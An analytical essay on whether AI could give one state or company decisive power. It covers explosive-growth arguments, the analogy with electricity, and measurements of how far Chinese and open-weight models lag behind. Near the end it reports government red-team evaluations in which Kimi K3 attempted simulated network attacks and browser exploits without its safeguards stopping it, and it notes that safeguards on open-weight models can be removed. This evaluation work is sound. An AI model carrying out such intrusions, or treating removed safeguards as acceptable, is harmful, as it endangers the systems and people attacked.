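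By a rough calculation, American productive capital, such as factories, machines and infrastructure, would have to double about every 3.8 months to overtake the rest of the world's within six months. This assumes that the world has about $400 trillion of such capital, as Davidson estimates, that the United States has a quarter of it, in line with its share of output, and that the other $300 trillion stays the same. Davidson estimates that capital would double in about a year just after AGI, which would raise the American share from 25 to only 32 percent in six months. He accepts that the AI available at the end of a software explosion might do much better, but thinks it is hard to know.

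Overtaking the rest of the world would be far harder for a single company than for a country. Davidson imagines a company that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and keeps its monopoly on the best AI for another nine months. It would have to double its capital every month to do so. He thinks this is unlikely, though less absurd than it sounds.

Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how much bargaining power the leader's suppliers would have. Davidson thought ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and work with the second-best AI company instead. Kokotajlo replied that a company with superintelligence could buy ASML, hack it, or lure away its staff and suppliers. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, since such companies keep secrets on machines with no internet connection and in their employees' heads. He also thought replacing ASML's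 equipment would take months, because it draws on many years of work by ASML's suppliers.

Kokotajlo's answer to the copying problem is convincing only if takeoff is very fast. In that case the leader might not need to outgrow other countries, because it could have the kind of military lead that Aschenbrenner describes. In a slower takeoff, economic growth would matter more as a route to dominance, but rivals would also have more time to copy the leader.

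### Claiming resources in space

Davidson also argues that a country could outgrow the others by using resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest might increase its output about a billionfold, unless it ran out of materials first.

Expanding into space would not necessarily increase the leader's share. If countries claim resources in proportion to their economies, a country with 60 percent of world output gets 60 percent of the solar system. To get nearly all of it, the leader would need some advantage from arriving first, such as the ability to keep others out. Davidson leaves open whether such an advantage exists. Other countries would have strong reasons to resist if they foresaw this outcome, although the leader might convince them that it would respect their sovereignty.

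Even dividing the solar system in proportion to economic output could make a temporary lead permanent. In the earlier example, suppose that each economy stops growing when it reaches 6,000, because technology has gone as far as it can. The larger economy gets there in year 99 and the smaller one in year 149, after which they are equal. But if they divide the solar system this way in year 99, the larger one gets 98 percent of it and can keep that share indefinitely.

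The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from appropriating any part of space, so a government that claimed most of the solar system would break a clear international norm. This is hard to reconcile with Davidson's claim that a country could dominate "without breaking any international norms".

The essay also sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objected that the American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson conceded that he had overlooked this, but replied that such a large economic lead would bring a technological lead that would probably, at some point, let the leader remove its rivals' ability to retaliate. If his argument depends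 on that reply, growth is a way to reach military superiority rather than an alternative to it.

### Why most economists expect much slower growth

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth very much. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists and 52 AI experts, along with skilled forecasters and members of the public. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s.

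Economists and AI experts also gave forecasts for a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average. If it happened, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, with a range from 1 to 7 percent, and the median AI expert expected 5.3 percent. An economy takes 20 years to double at 3.5 percent growth and ten years at 7 percent, while Davidson's argument needs it to double every couple of years.

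These economists' doubts therefore went beyond whether AI would improve. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of disagreement about how soon it will arrive. But only a small fraction of the 4,866 experts they contacted took part in the survey. Its scenario also describes AI that can do most tasks, while Davidson's argument assumes AI and robots that can do all of them.

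*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, gives the economists' reasons. Some pointed out that earlier technologies such as electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. Others expected ageing populations, trade wars and conflict to hold growth back, or noted that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. This last reason is weaker than it looks, since no developed economy has ever been able to manufacture workers. Construction time is a better objection, because a robot economy needs factories and power to make more robots.

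In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones thinks AI may well accelerate growth, but that "weak links" will delay the acceleration. For example, people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because a human still has to decide what the computer should work on.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) turns this idea into a model in which every task is essential and no amount of one can fully make up for a shortage of another. A simple version has two tasks, with output equal to 1 / (1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the amounts of each task done. If both are 1, output is one-half. If machines then do an unlimited amount of the first task, output rises only to 1 and stays there unless b also increases.

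Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth accelerates for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth explodes once machines take over the last weak links, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. The dates deserve little confidence, because Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary and rely on ChatGPT's answers to infer how quickly past tasks were automated.

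Weak links could delay explosive growth without ruling it out. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones's work with a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can still explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. But if growth doesn't explode until 2060, rivals will have decades to copy the leader's technology, and the country with the best AI today may not have the largest economy by then.

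## The case that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, and favour the best adopters

Some of the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expected only modest growth from AI because electricity had taken decades to raise productivity. Several political scientists and computer scientists have used the same comparison to forecast how AI will affect power between states. They think AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but about as slowly. On this view, the countries that use AI most widely will gain the most, whether or not they built the best models first.

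The forecast depends on AI being a general-purpose technology. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) identifies such technologies by three features, as most economists do: continual improvement, uses in many sectors, and a dependence on changes in related technologies. Computers have all three. Aircraft engines kept improving and worked well with other technologies, but have too few uses to qualify.

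Much of the delay came from the need to change other technologies, and factories are the standard example. Before electricity, one large steam engine powered a whole factory through gears and belts. Owners at first replaced steam with electric power and left the rest of the factory as it was. This didn't work, as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote lecture to AI researchers. The gains came when owners realised that they could send electricity wherever they needed it, give each machine its own motor, and arrange the machines in the order of the work, as on an assembly line. This took new machine tools, new layouts, and different ways of training and hiring workers. Narayanan puts the whole process at 40 years.

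Ding and Dafoe give a similar figure for American industry as a whole, where electrification took off only in the 1920s, four decades after advances like the dynamo and the light bulb. Electrical technology kept improving in the meantime. If AI follows the same pattern, we can infer little from rapid progress in the models about how soon economies will change.

### How armed forces adopted electricity

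Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Allan Dafoe, who then headed work on long-term strategy at the AI company DeepMind, studied whether electricity changed armed forces in the same slow way it changed factories. They proposed that a general-purpose technology affects military power broadly, through many uses instead of one great weapon, and indirectly, by making industry more productive. They also proposed that its largest effects come late.

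Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, wireless telegraphy and electric firing of guns, rather than the terrible weapons people at the time expected. A magazine had predicted in 1911 that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores and guns would be as obsolete as the bow. Electrical communications and range finders let the crew of the dreadnought, the most important new battleship of the period, direct all its heavy guns centrally and hit targets much further away. British radio intelligence tracked German submarines in the First World War, and British codebreakers exposed the Zimmermann telegram, a secret German diplomatic message.

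Electricity increased military power indirectly, through mass production. Factories with electric motors could make standardised weapons in huge numbers, and during the First World War the American government restricted civilian electricity use in key industrial centres to supply these factories. In the Second World War, American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft. Electricity was only one of many reasons for this output, so its contribution to military power is hard to measure.

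The delays were long even for the leaders. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Ding and Dafoe traced two electrical innovations across several armed forces and found that the earliest adopters did not use them widely until just before the First World War. Later adopters took until the 1920s and 1930s, or until after the Second World War. Radar arrived in the 1940s, though it rests on a discovery made in 1888.

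Armed forces also had to rely on civilian industry, which had far more uses for electricity and far more money to develop it. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army's coastal forts ran on direct current while civilian industry was moving to alternating current. The army eventually adopted the civilian standard because separate systems were too expensive to maintain.

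### Britain, Russia and the submarine

If armed forces depend on civilian industry, those backed by a strong electrical industry should have gained most from electricity. Ding and Dafoe tested this by comparing two great powers, Britain and Russia. By the First World War, Britain had effective wireless communications and electric fire control. Russia's output of electricity per head didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

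The Russian military funded research, trained scientists and subsidised industry. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1904 it became the first military to jam an enemy's radio in battle. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers. When the First World War cut off these imports, Russian industry couldn't replace them.

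The weakness was obvious at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, where Germany captured 100,000 Russian soldiers. One of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also did not know how to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders.

Russia's failure with electricity has other possible explanations. Russia was poorer than Britain, and its commanders may have been slower to accept new technology. To test these explanations, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which entered service in the same period and also changed warfare, but had very few civilian uses. If either explanation were right, Russia should have failed with submarines as well.

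Russia did much better with submarines than with electrification. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes matched the best foreign boats. In 1912 it launched the world's first submarine minelayer. British submarines sank 15 merchant ships in the Baltic, and Russia's Bars class sank eight there in 1916 and 1917. Submarines needed a small group of specialists, which Russia had, while electrification needed skilled people and equipment almost everywhere.

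The comparison involves the same two countries in the same period, which makes general backwardness a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. A poor country can concentrate its best engineers on 18 submarines and still be unable to supply telephones, operators and spare parts to an army of millions, so general poverty could produce the same pattern as a weak electrical industry. The comparison also mixes two services, since Tannenberg was the army's failure and the submarines belonged to the navy. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that electricity is a single case. It can show that a general-purpose technology may spread this way, but not how often that happens.

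### Why the strongest may get stronger

Ding and Dafoe conclude that a slow, civilian-led technology can reinforce the position of the country with the strongest military if that country also has the strongest civilian industry in the technology. Companies sell such technologies to anyone, which could reduce military gaps, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz suggested in 2018 that AI might have this effect. Ding and Dafoe reply that an army doesn't become electrified just by buying dynamos.

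The electricity analogy gives some reason to expect the United States to stay ahead, because it happens to have both the strongest military and the largest share of the world's AI computing power. So the analogy doesn't by itself imply that AI will make states more equal in power. If the best civilian AI industry belonged to a country with a weaker military, the same reasoning would imply a major shift in the balance of power.

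Ding and Dafoe expect AI to matter more for communications, intelligence, logistics and decision-making than for autonomous weapons. They also think a broad supply of ordinary AI engineers will help a military more than a few star researchers. They count from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s and suggest the largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s.

That date is very rough. It assumes a delay of about 40 years, as in American industry. Ding and Dafoe place the end of military electrification in the Second World War, about 75 years after the dynamo of 1866, and adding 75 years to 2012 gives 2087. The study supports an estimate of "decades" much more strongly than it supports any specific date.

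### Ding's theory of how countries rise

Ding applied similar reasoning to whole economies in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He proposes in *Research*, a summary of his publications, that economic leadership goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most successfully through its whole economy. He argues against the theory that a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries, or "leading sectors", and tests both theories on three industrial revolutions.

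| Industrial revolution | Celebrated lead in a new industry | What spread widely | Country that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | British cotton textiles | Mechanisation and the factory system | Britain |
| Second | German chemicals | Machine tools and interchangeable parts | United States |
| Third | Japanese consumer electronics | Computers | United States |

Britain led in both invention and adoption, so its success fits either theory at first sight. But Wellisz (2024) explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book, that textiles accounted for only a small part of the later rise in British productivity, most of which came from mechanisation in other industries. Germany is a clearer test. It had the leading chemists, but the United States was better at spreading basic chemical processes across many industries, and it was the United States that overtook Britain.

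Japan is the most useful case because the leading-sector theory's prediction failed there. Japanese companies dominated several new industries in the 1980s, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. Instead, Japan stagnated in the 1990s while American productivity grew quickly. Ding attributes this to computers spreading much more widely in the United States. Ding and Dafoe calculate that the United States still had nearly twice as many computers per head as Japan between 2000 and 2005.

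Ding thinks engineering skills explain much of the difference. A country needs many people who can adapt a technology to particular jobs, and institutions to train them. These institutions included mechanics' institutes with evening lectures in the first industrial revolution, and computer science degrees in the third. In a statistical comparison of many more countries, he also finds a link between software engineering skills and computer use.

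On this basis, Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to benefit from AI. China does well on research spending, scientific papers and patents, but less well on software adoption by companies. He therefore thinks it a mistake for Washington to concentrate on keeping the latest inventions from China. In his view, the government should instead train more engineers and keep admitting Chinese students who become engineers.

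### What reviewers doubted

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews that raise several problems with Ding's theory, along with his reply. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist who had earlier argued that general-purpose technologies level the balance of power, finds the historical evidence persuasive but objects that the theory explains the past better than the future, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can estimate this early, for example by counting how many different types of patent mention a technology. The objection is weaker for AI, which people already use in many kinds of work.

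Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen object that Ding doesn't specify in advance which kinds of schools and training will spread a technology well, so he risks calling a system good because the technology spread. Ding concedes that he gives no precise recipe and that the successful institutions changed from one revolution to the next. This makes it hard to use his theory to predict whether the American or the Chinese system will be better at spreading AI.

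David Kang thinks Japan failed to catch up simply because it had too few people. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's output per head peaked at about 85 percent of the American level, and its total output reached 71 percent. These two figures can't come from the same measure. Japan had about half the American population, so at 85 percent of American output per head its economy would have been about 43 percent as large. Kang's point therefore holds. To match the American economy, Japan needed to be about twice as productive per person as the United States, and no amount of computer use was likely to achieve that.

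China has about four times the American population, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of America's output per head. Ding objects that a large population also consumes resources that a state could otherwise turn into power. This is true, but China could still become a much stronger rival than Japan was, even if it uses AI less well than the United States.

The three industrial revolutions also suggest that adopting technology well brings an advantage far short of a decisive strategic one. Britain and then the United States became the world's leading economy, and Britain conquered many societies that had not industrialised. But faster adoption alone did not let either country dictate to the other industrial powers.

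### AI as "normal" technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies the electricity comparison to AI in the most detail. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world over decades, at a pace that people and institutions decide. A normal technology can still be important. They count electricity and the internet as normal, and Narayanan compares AI's likely effects to those of the industrial revolution.

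They separate invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review in the online law journal Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool. For AI, their essay also describes a final and slowest stage, in which organisations reorganise around the technology, as factories once did. In his 2026 lecture, Narayanan argued that this stage had hardly begun, even in software engineering, where workers adopted AI early.

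Part of the delay comes from the unreliability of AI itself. Narayanan's research group tested models from three leading companies, released over about two years, and found that their accuracy rose sharply while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Two AI systems can both score 70 percent on a standard test but differ in reliability. One may always succeed on the same 70 percent of tasks, so a company can use it for those. The other may fail unpredictably on any task 30 percent of the time, which makes it nearly useless without supervision.

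The rest of the delay comes from work that AI doesn't speed up. Narayanan estimates that writing and fixing code was only about a third of a software engineer's job. The other two-thirds includes finding out what customers need and taking responsibility for the result. If AI cut the time spent on code to zero and nothing else changed, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast (1 ÷ ⅔).

*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay by Second Thoughts, interprets it to mean that each generation of AI has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one, because AI needs real-world experience to improve. If so, the pace of deployment would limit the speed of takeoff, and no laboratory could get far ahead of the economy around it. *Lab vs. Life* also notes the opposing suggestion that very capable AI would develop general skills that carry over to new areas without much feedback.

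In posts from May 2026 in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI is adopted slowly but the ability to build it spreads very fast. They write that other states can match the best models within months, and that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Having the best model would then bring little lasting advantage, and states would compete mainly on how well they used models they all had.

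They also point out that growth and unemployment have so far been unremarkable. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about the dangers of AI, agrees that the economic evidence to date fits their account. But it fits the rival account almost as well, because people who expect an intelligence explosion don't expect national statistics to show it before it begins. The blogger oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that effects that are gradual at first don't have to stay gradual.

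### Horowitz and Kahn's case against a sprint

In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025), Horowitz, who worked on emerging technologies at the Pentagon, and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, argue that the United States is preparing for a sprint to AGI when it is actually in a marathon. Researchers can't agree on what AGI is, so there is no agreed finish line. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument in May 2025, calling it "seductive but misguided" to treat AGI as a milestone (Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

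Horowitz and Kahn use the history of electricity to argue that nobody can keep a technology like it to themselves. Making electricity useful took thousands of people in many countries, and no company or country captured the world market or stopped others from inventing. They say the same of the combustion engine. Nicolaus Otto built his in Germany in 1876, but the first company to dominate the car market was Ford, an American firm whose great innovation was in production.

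They recommend that the government train its staff to use AI, modernise its computer systems and spend billions buying AI tools. They worry that China is already doing this. Under its "AI Plus" programme, China aims for wide use across industry by 2027, and they think it may be ahead in adopting robots. But Ding, whose theory is much the same, expects the United States to win the adoption race. So even if the best adopter will win, it isn't clear which state that will be.

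Part of Horowitz and Kahn's essay has aged badly. They doubted that superintelligence was near because the models of 2025 still reasoned shallowly and generalised poorly, and because GPT-5 looked like an ordinary improvement. By May 2026 even Kapoor and Narayanan saw "mounting evidence" that AI agents could work for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no human help. Horowitz and Kahn's argument about adoption doesn't depend on the models' weaknesses, since they expect even transformative models to spread through the same slow process. But their advice to put practical uses ahead of AGI is much less attractive if AGI is close.

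### Whether AI could do the work of adoption itself

People had to redesign factories to use electricity well, but sufficiently capable AI might do the redesigning itself. It could write the software that connects it to a company's existing systems, plan new ways of working and train the staff. Every other copy could then use what one copy had learned in one company. Unlike an electric motor in a steam-age factory, an AI worker could also start with the email, documents and programs that human workers already use. If old companies were slow to change, new ones built around AI could take their customers.

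Wei and Solingen briefly ask whether AI is unique because it replaces workers quickly and so drives its own diffusion. Ding doesn't address this question in his reply to his reviewers. He and Dafoe had only noted that the autonomy of some AI systems might limit the comparison with electricity. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly. It interprets Narayanan and Kapoor as relying on safety worries that would make people reluctant to use AI for years or even decades. A government might give such worries much less weight if it thought its rival was about to overtake it.

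A rough calculation shows how much difference this objection could make. Suppose thinking, designing and training took 30 of the 40 years needed to electrify factories, and physical construction took the other ten. If AI could do the first part ten times as fast but couldn't speed up construction, the process would still take 13 years (3 + 10). That is much faster than electricity, but far longer than an American lead of about seven months. For adoption to take only a year or two, AI would also have to speed up construction, probably with large numbers of robots.

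Narayanan replies partly that people made the same mistake about electricity. They expected it to be a drop-in replacement for steam, as some now expect AI to be a drop-in replacement for workers. He also denies that self-improving AI would quickly transform the economy. He expects it to improve most at things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and much less at creativity, which nobody knows how to test. Progress can also be delayed outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment, for example, may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, however clever its inventor.

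These are good reasons to doubt that AI would transform a whole economy overnight. They are weaker as an argument about war, because a government that feared defeat could waive many of the rules that slow a drug company. Narayanan also says his framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He thus concedes a good deal to people who expect an intelligence explosion, although he doubts that even this would make human work unnecessary.

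A state might not need to transform its economy to gain an advantage from AI. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can do harm with AI without slow organisational change. A hacking unit or a weapons laboratory could adopt AI long before most of the economy did. In Ding and Dafoe's terms, AI would then be more like the submarine, which needed only a small group of experts and was useful within a few years.

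Electricity also had early military uses of this kind, and even countries that were behind could adopt them. Russia, for example, used radio jamming in 1904 but still lost the war against Japan the following year. An early use of AI would have to achieve far more than that to give one state a decisive advantage over a rival with nuclear weapons.

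## The case that rivals will catch up within months

Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that other states can match the best models within months follows an older argument about how technology spreads between armed forces, which Horowitz applied to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). A government can keep a purely military technology secret, and few outsiders have a reason to build one. Companies want to sell civilian technology as widely as they can, and their competitors soon offer something similar for less. If the AI armed forces need is close to the AI companies sell, Horowitz expected it to reach many militaries quickly, so being first would bring little lasting advantage. He expected military uses with no civilian equivalent to spread more slowly.

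Drezner argued in *Technological Change and International Relations* (2019) that a technology does most to level the balance of power when private companies drive its development and its fixed costs are low, because many countries can then afford to take part. Private companies drive frontier AI, but its fixed costs are now very high, since training one of the best models takes data centres that cost billions of dollars. Drezner's reasoning therefore suggests that few countries will build such models. But when a company publishes an open-weight model, it has already paid for the training, and everyone else only has to pay to run it.

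Ding and Dafoe argue that selling AI to everyone would not equalize military power, because armies also need the skills and industry to use it. The measurements below compare only the models, so they can't show whether Ding and Dafoe are right.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI calculates the gap between American and Chinese models for every day since 2023. It takes the best Chinese model available that day and measures the time since the leading American model last had the same score or a lower one on the Epoch index. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. The gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. American companies built every model at the frontier during this period.

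A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then drops suddenly. It reached 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Epoch AI's data end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI had released that April. The gap was then about eight months, but one good release could have halved it.

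In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results had put the model level with American models that were only two months old.

CAISI's method comes from educational testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task. The probability that a model succeeds is then:

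p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converts the models' abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that a commercial index from the firm Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap while CAISI showed a widening one. The suspicion is reasonable, but CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and two months later it reported a smaller gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2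 from December, a lag of six months. At hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also measures hacking ability. It put the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks in mid-2026. Its estimate for most of 2025 had been six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The two ranges overlap, so they don't support one technology executive's claim to NDTV that the gap was collapsing exponentially and would soon disappear. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* doesn't support that claim either. It found that GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, was level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

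### The dispute over Kimi K3

The strongest recent evidence that China has caught up is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. NDTV reports that within hours it became the first Chinese model to top the coding leaderboard run by Arena, a site where people vote on competing models' answers. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* adds that only the two newest American models scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, concluded that China had caught up in frontier AI.

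In government tests of hacking ability, however, Kimi K3 fell well behind the best American models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target, and Kimi K3 managed none.

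The assessment was preliminary, covered only hacking and did not estimate the lag in months. Kimi K3 might be closer to the frontier at other work, and it did beat GLM-5.2, which reached only step 11. But Kimi K3 never succeeded at a task its rivals completed half the time, so it has not caught up at that task, and hacking is one of the abilities that matter most to states.

### Why the measures disagree

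Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent on a public leaderboard, and called the gap effectively closed. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

Stanford's figure comes from votes on Arena, where users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Arena turns these choices into a score for each model. The best models score around 1,500, so a 2.7 percent gap is about 40 points, which means that users prefer the leading model about 56 percent of the time. The 2.7 percent figure itself means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, users' preferences would be the same but the gap would fall to 1.6 percent.

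Users also vote based on what they can judge quickly. Most people can tell which of two web pages looks better, but few will notice a hidden flaw in a long program. A model can therefore please nearly as many users as its rival and still be much worse at difficult work.

Some tests are also too easy to separate the best models. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro depend heavily on the choice of test.

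| Test (percentage scores) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Best American model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school competition maths (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74 | 75 | 90 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 32 | 39 | 71 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44 | 42 | 80 |
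| Attacking browser flaws (ExploitBench) | not tested | 21 | 57 |

The maths test no longer has questions hard enough to separate the best models, so similar scores on it are not evidence that the gap has closed.

PortBench is the only test in the table that CAISI keeps private. Developers can tune a model to public tests, or train it on the answers by accident, and Epoch AI thinks the makers of open-weight models do more of this tuning. But the two public hacking tests also show large gaps, so tuning can't be the whole explanation, and a test's difficulty seems to matter at least as much as whether it is private.

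Artificial Analysis changed both in October 2026, when it rebuilt its index so that questions that were private or had hidden answers made up 60 percent of the score. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The new index also counts long practical tasks more heavily, so private questions account for only part of the change. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on one of the nine tests, which measures work at a computer's command line. The 12-point gap also depends on counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight before Moonshot had published its weights. The best model whose weights were already public was 26 points behind.

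Replacing the tests makes it harder to track the gap over time. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that all past models shouldn't be judged by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits a particular era. An old test can't distinguish between today's best models, and a new one may be so hard that every older model scores close to zero.

People who agree on models' scores can still disagree about how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. That put it above GPT-5 (150.0), which was then about eight months old, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months old. CAISI measures the lag from the release of a comparable American model, which would give eight months here. Epoch AI measures it from when the American frontier passed the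 Chinese model's score, which would give five. This choice probably explains part of the difference between their estimates.

Finally, these comparisons all leave out models that outsiders cannot test. Epoch AI warns that the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, which makes the true gap larger than it looks. Chinese companies could do the same, although those that publish their weights have less to hold back. This problem would be worse in a race like the one in *AI 2027*, where the leading company keeps its best models for its own research.

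Careful measurements of China's AI lag vary less than the headlines do, and most put it at four to eight months. A lag of a couple of weeks is hard to reconcile with the results on difficult tasks. It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect.

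"Catching up within months" means reaching the point where the leader was some months ago, not drawing level. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that people in Washington keep describing China as about to win, although evaluations have consistently shown it behind. She also doubts the usual reasons for expecting China to overtake the United States. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity, but it is short of the advanced chips it would need to use that electricity for AI. When she asked people in Washington how large an American lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

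### The spread to everyone else

For smaller states and private groups, the gap between open-weight and closed models matters more than the gap between China and the United States. These gaps are easy to confuse because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025.

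The four-month figure favors open models because Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

If Horowitz is right, many companies will probably compete to supply these models, as is happening in China. CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model in late 2025 and found it only modestly better than DeepSeek's, but noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier. A government that persuaded one of these companies to stop publishing its models would still have to persuade the others.

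People who expect AI to spread this fast worry less about one state dominating the world than about dangerous abilities reaching everyone. In one of its ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated company network. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten tasks to develop working attacks. Better safeguards would help only a little, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can remove them.

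Hardware still limits who can run Kimi K3. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each. Most people would have to rent access from a hosting company, which could refuse them, but a government or a large criminal organisation could run its own copy.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the cost of building AI with any given ability falls over time, so many others will later be able to do what only a few companies can do this year. Preventing that permanently would take ever more intrusive control over computing. Toner would instead use the "adaptation buffer", the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes common. Software companies could spend that time using the best models to find and repair flaws in their own products, and governments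 could prepare hospitals and power companies for attacks.

On CAISI's figures, the buffer for hacking was recently about four months, the time between Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2. That may be long enough to repair a web browser, which updates itself on most people's computers, but it is much too short to replace old equipment in a power station. The buffer helps only if defenders know it has started. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in an unreleased model can lengthen the buffer by keeping the model private, but the extra time doesn't help defenders if the company tells nobody.

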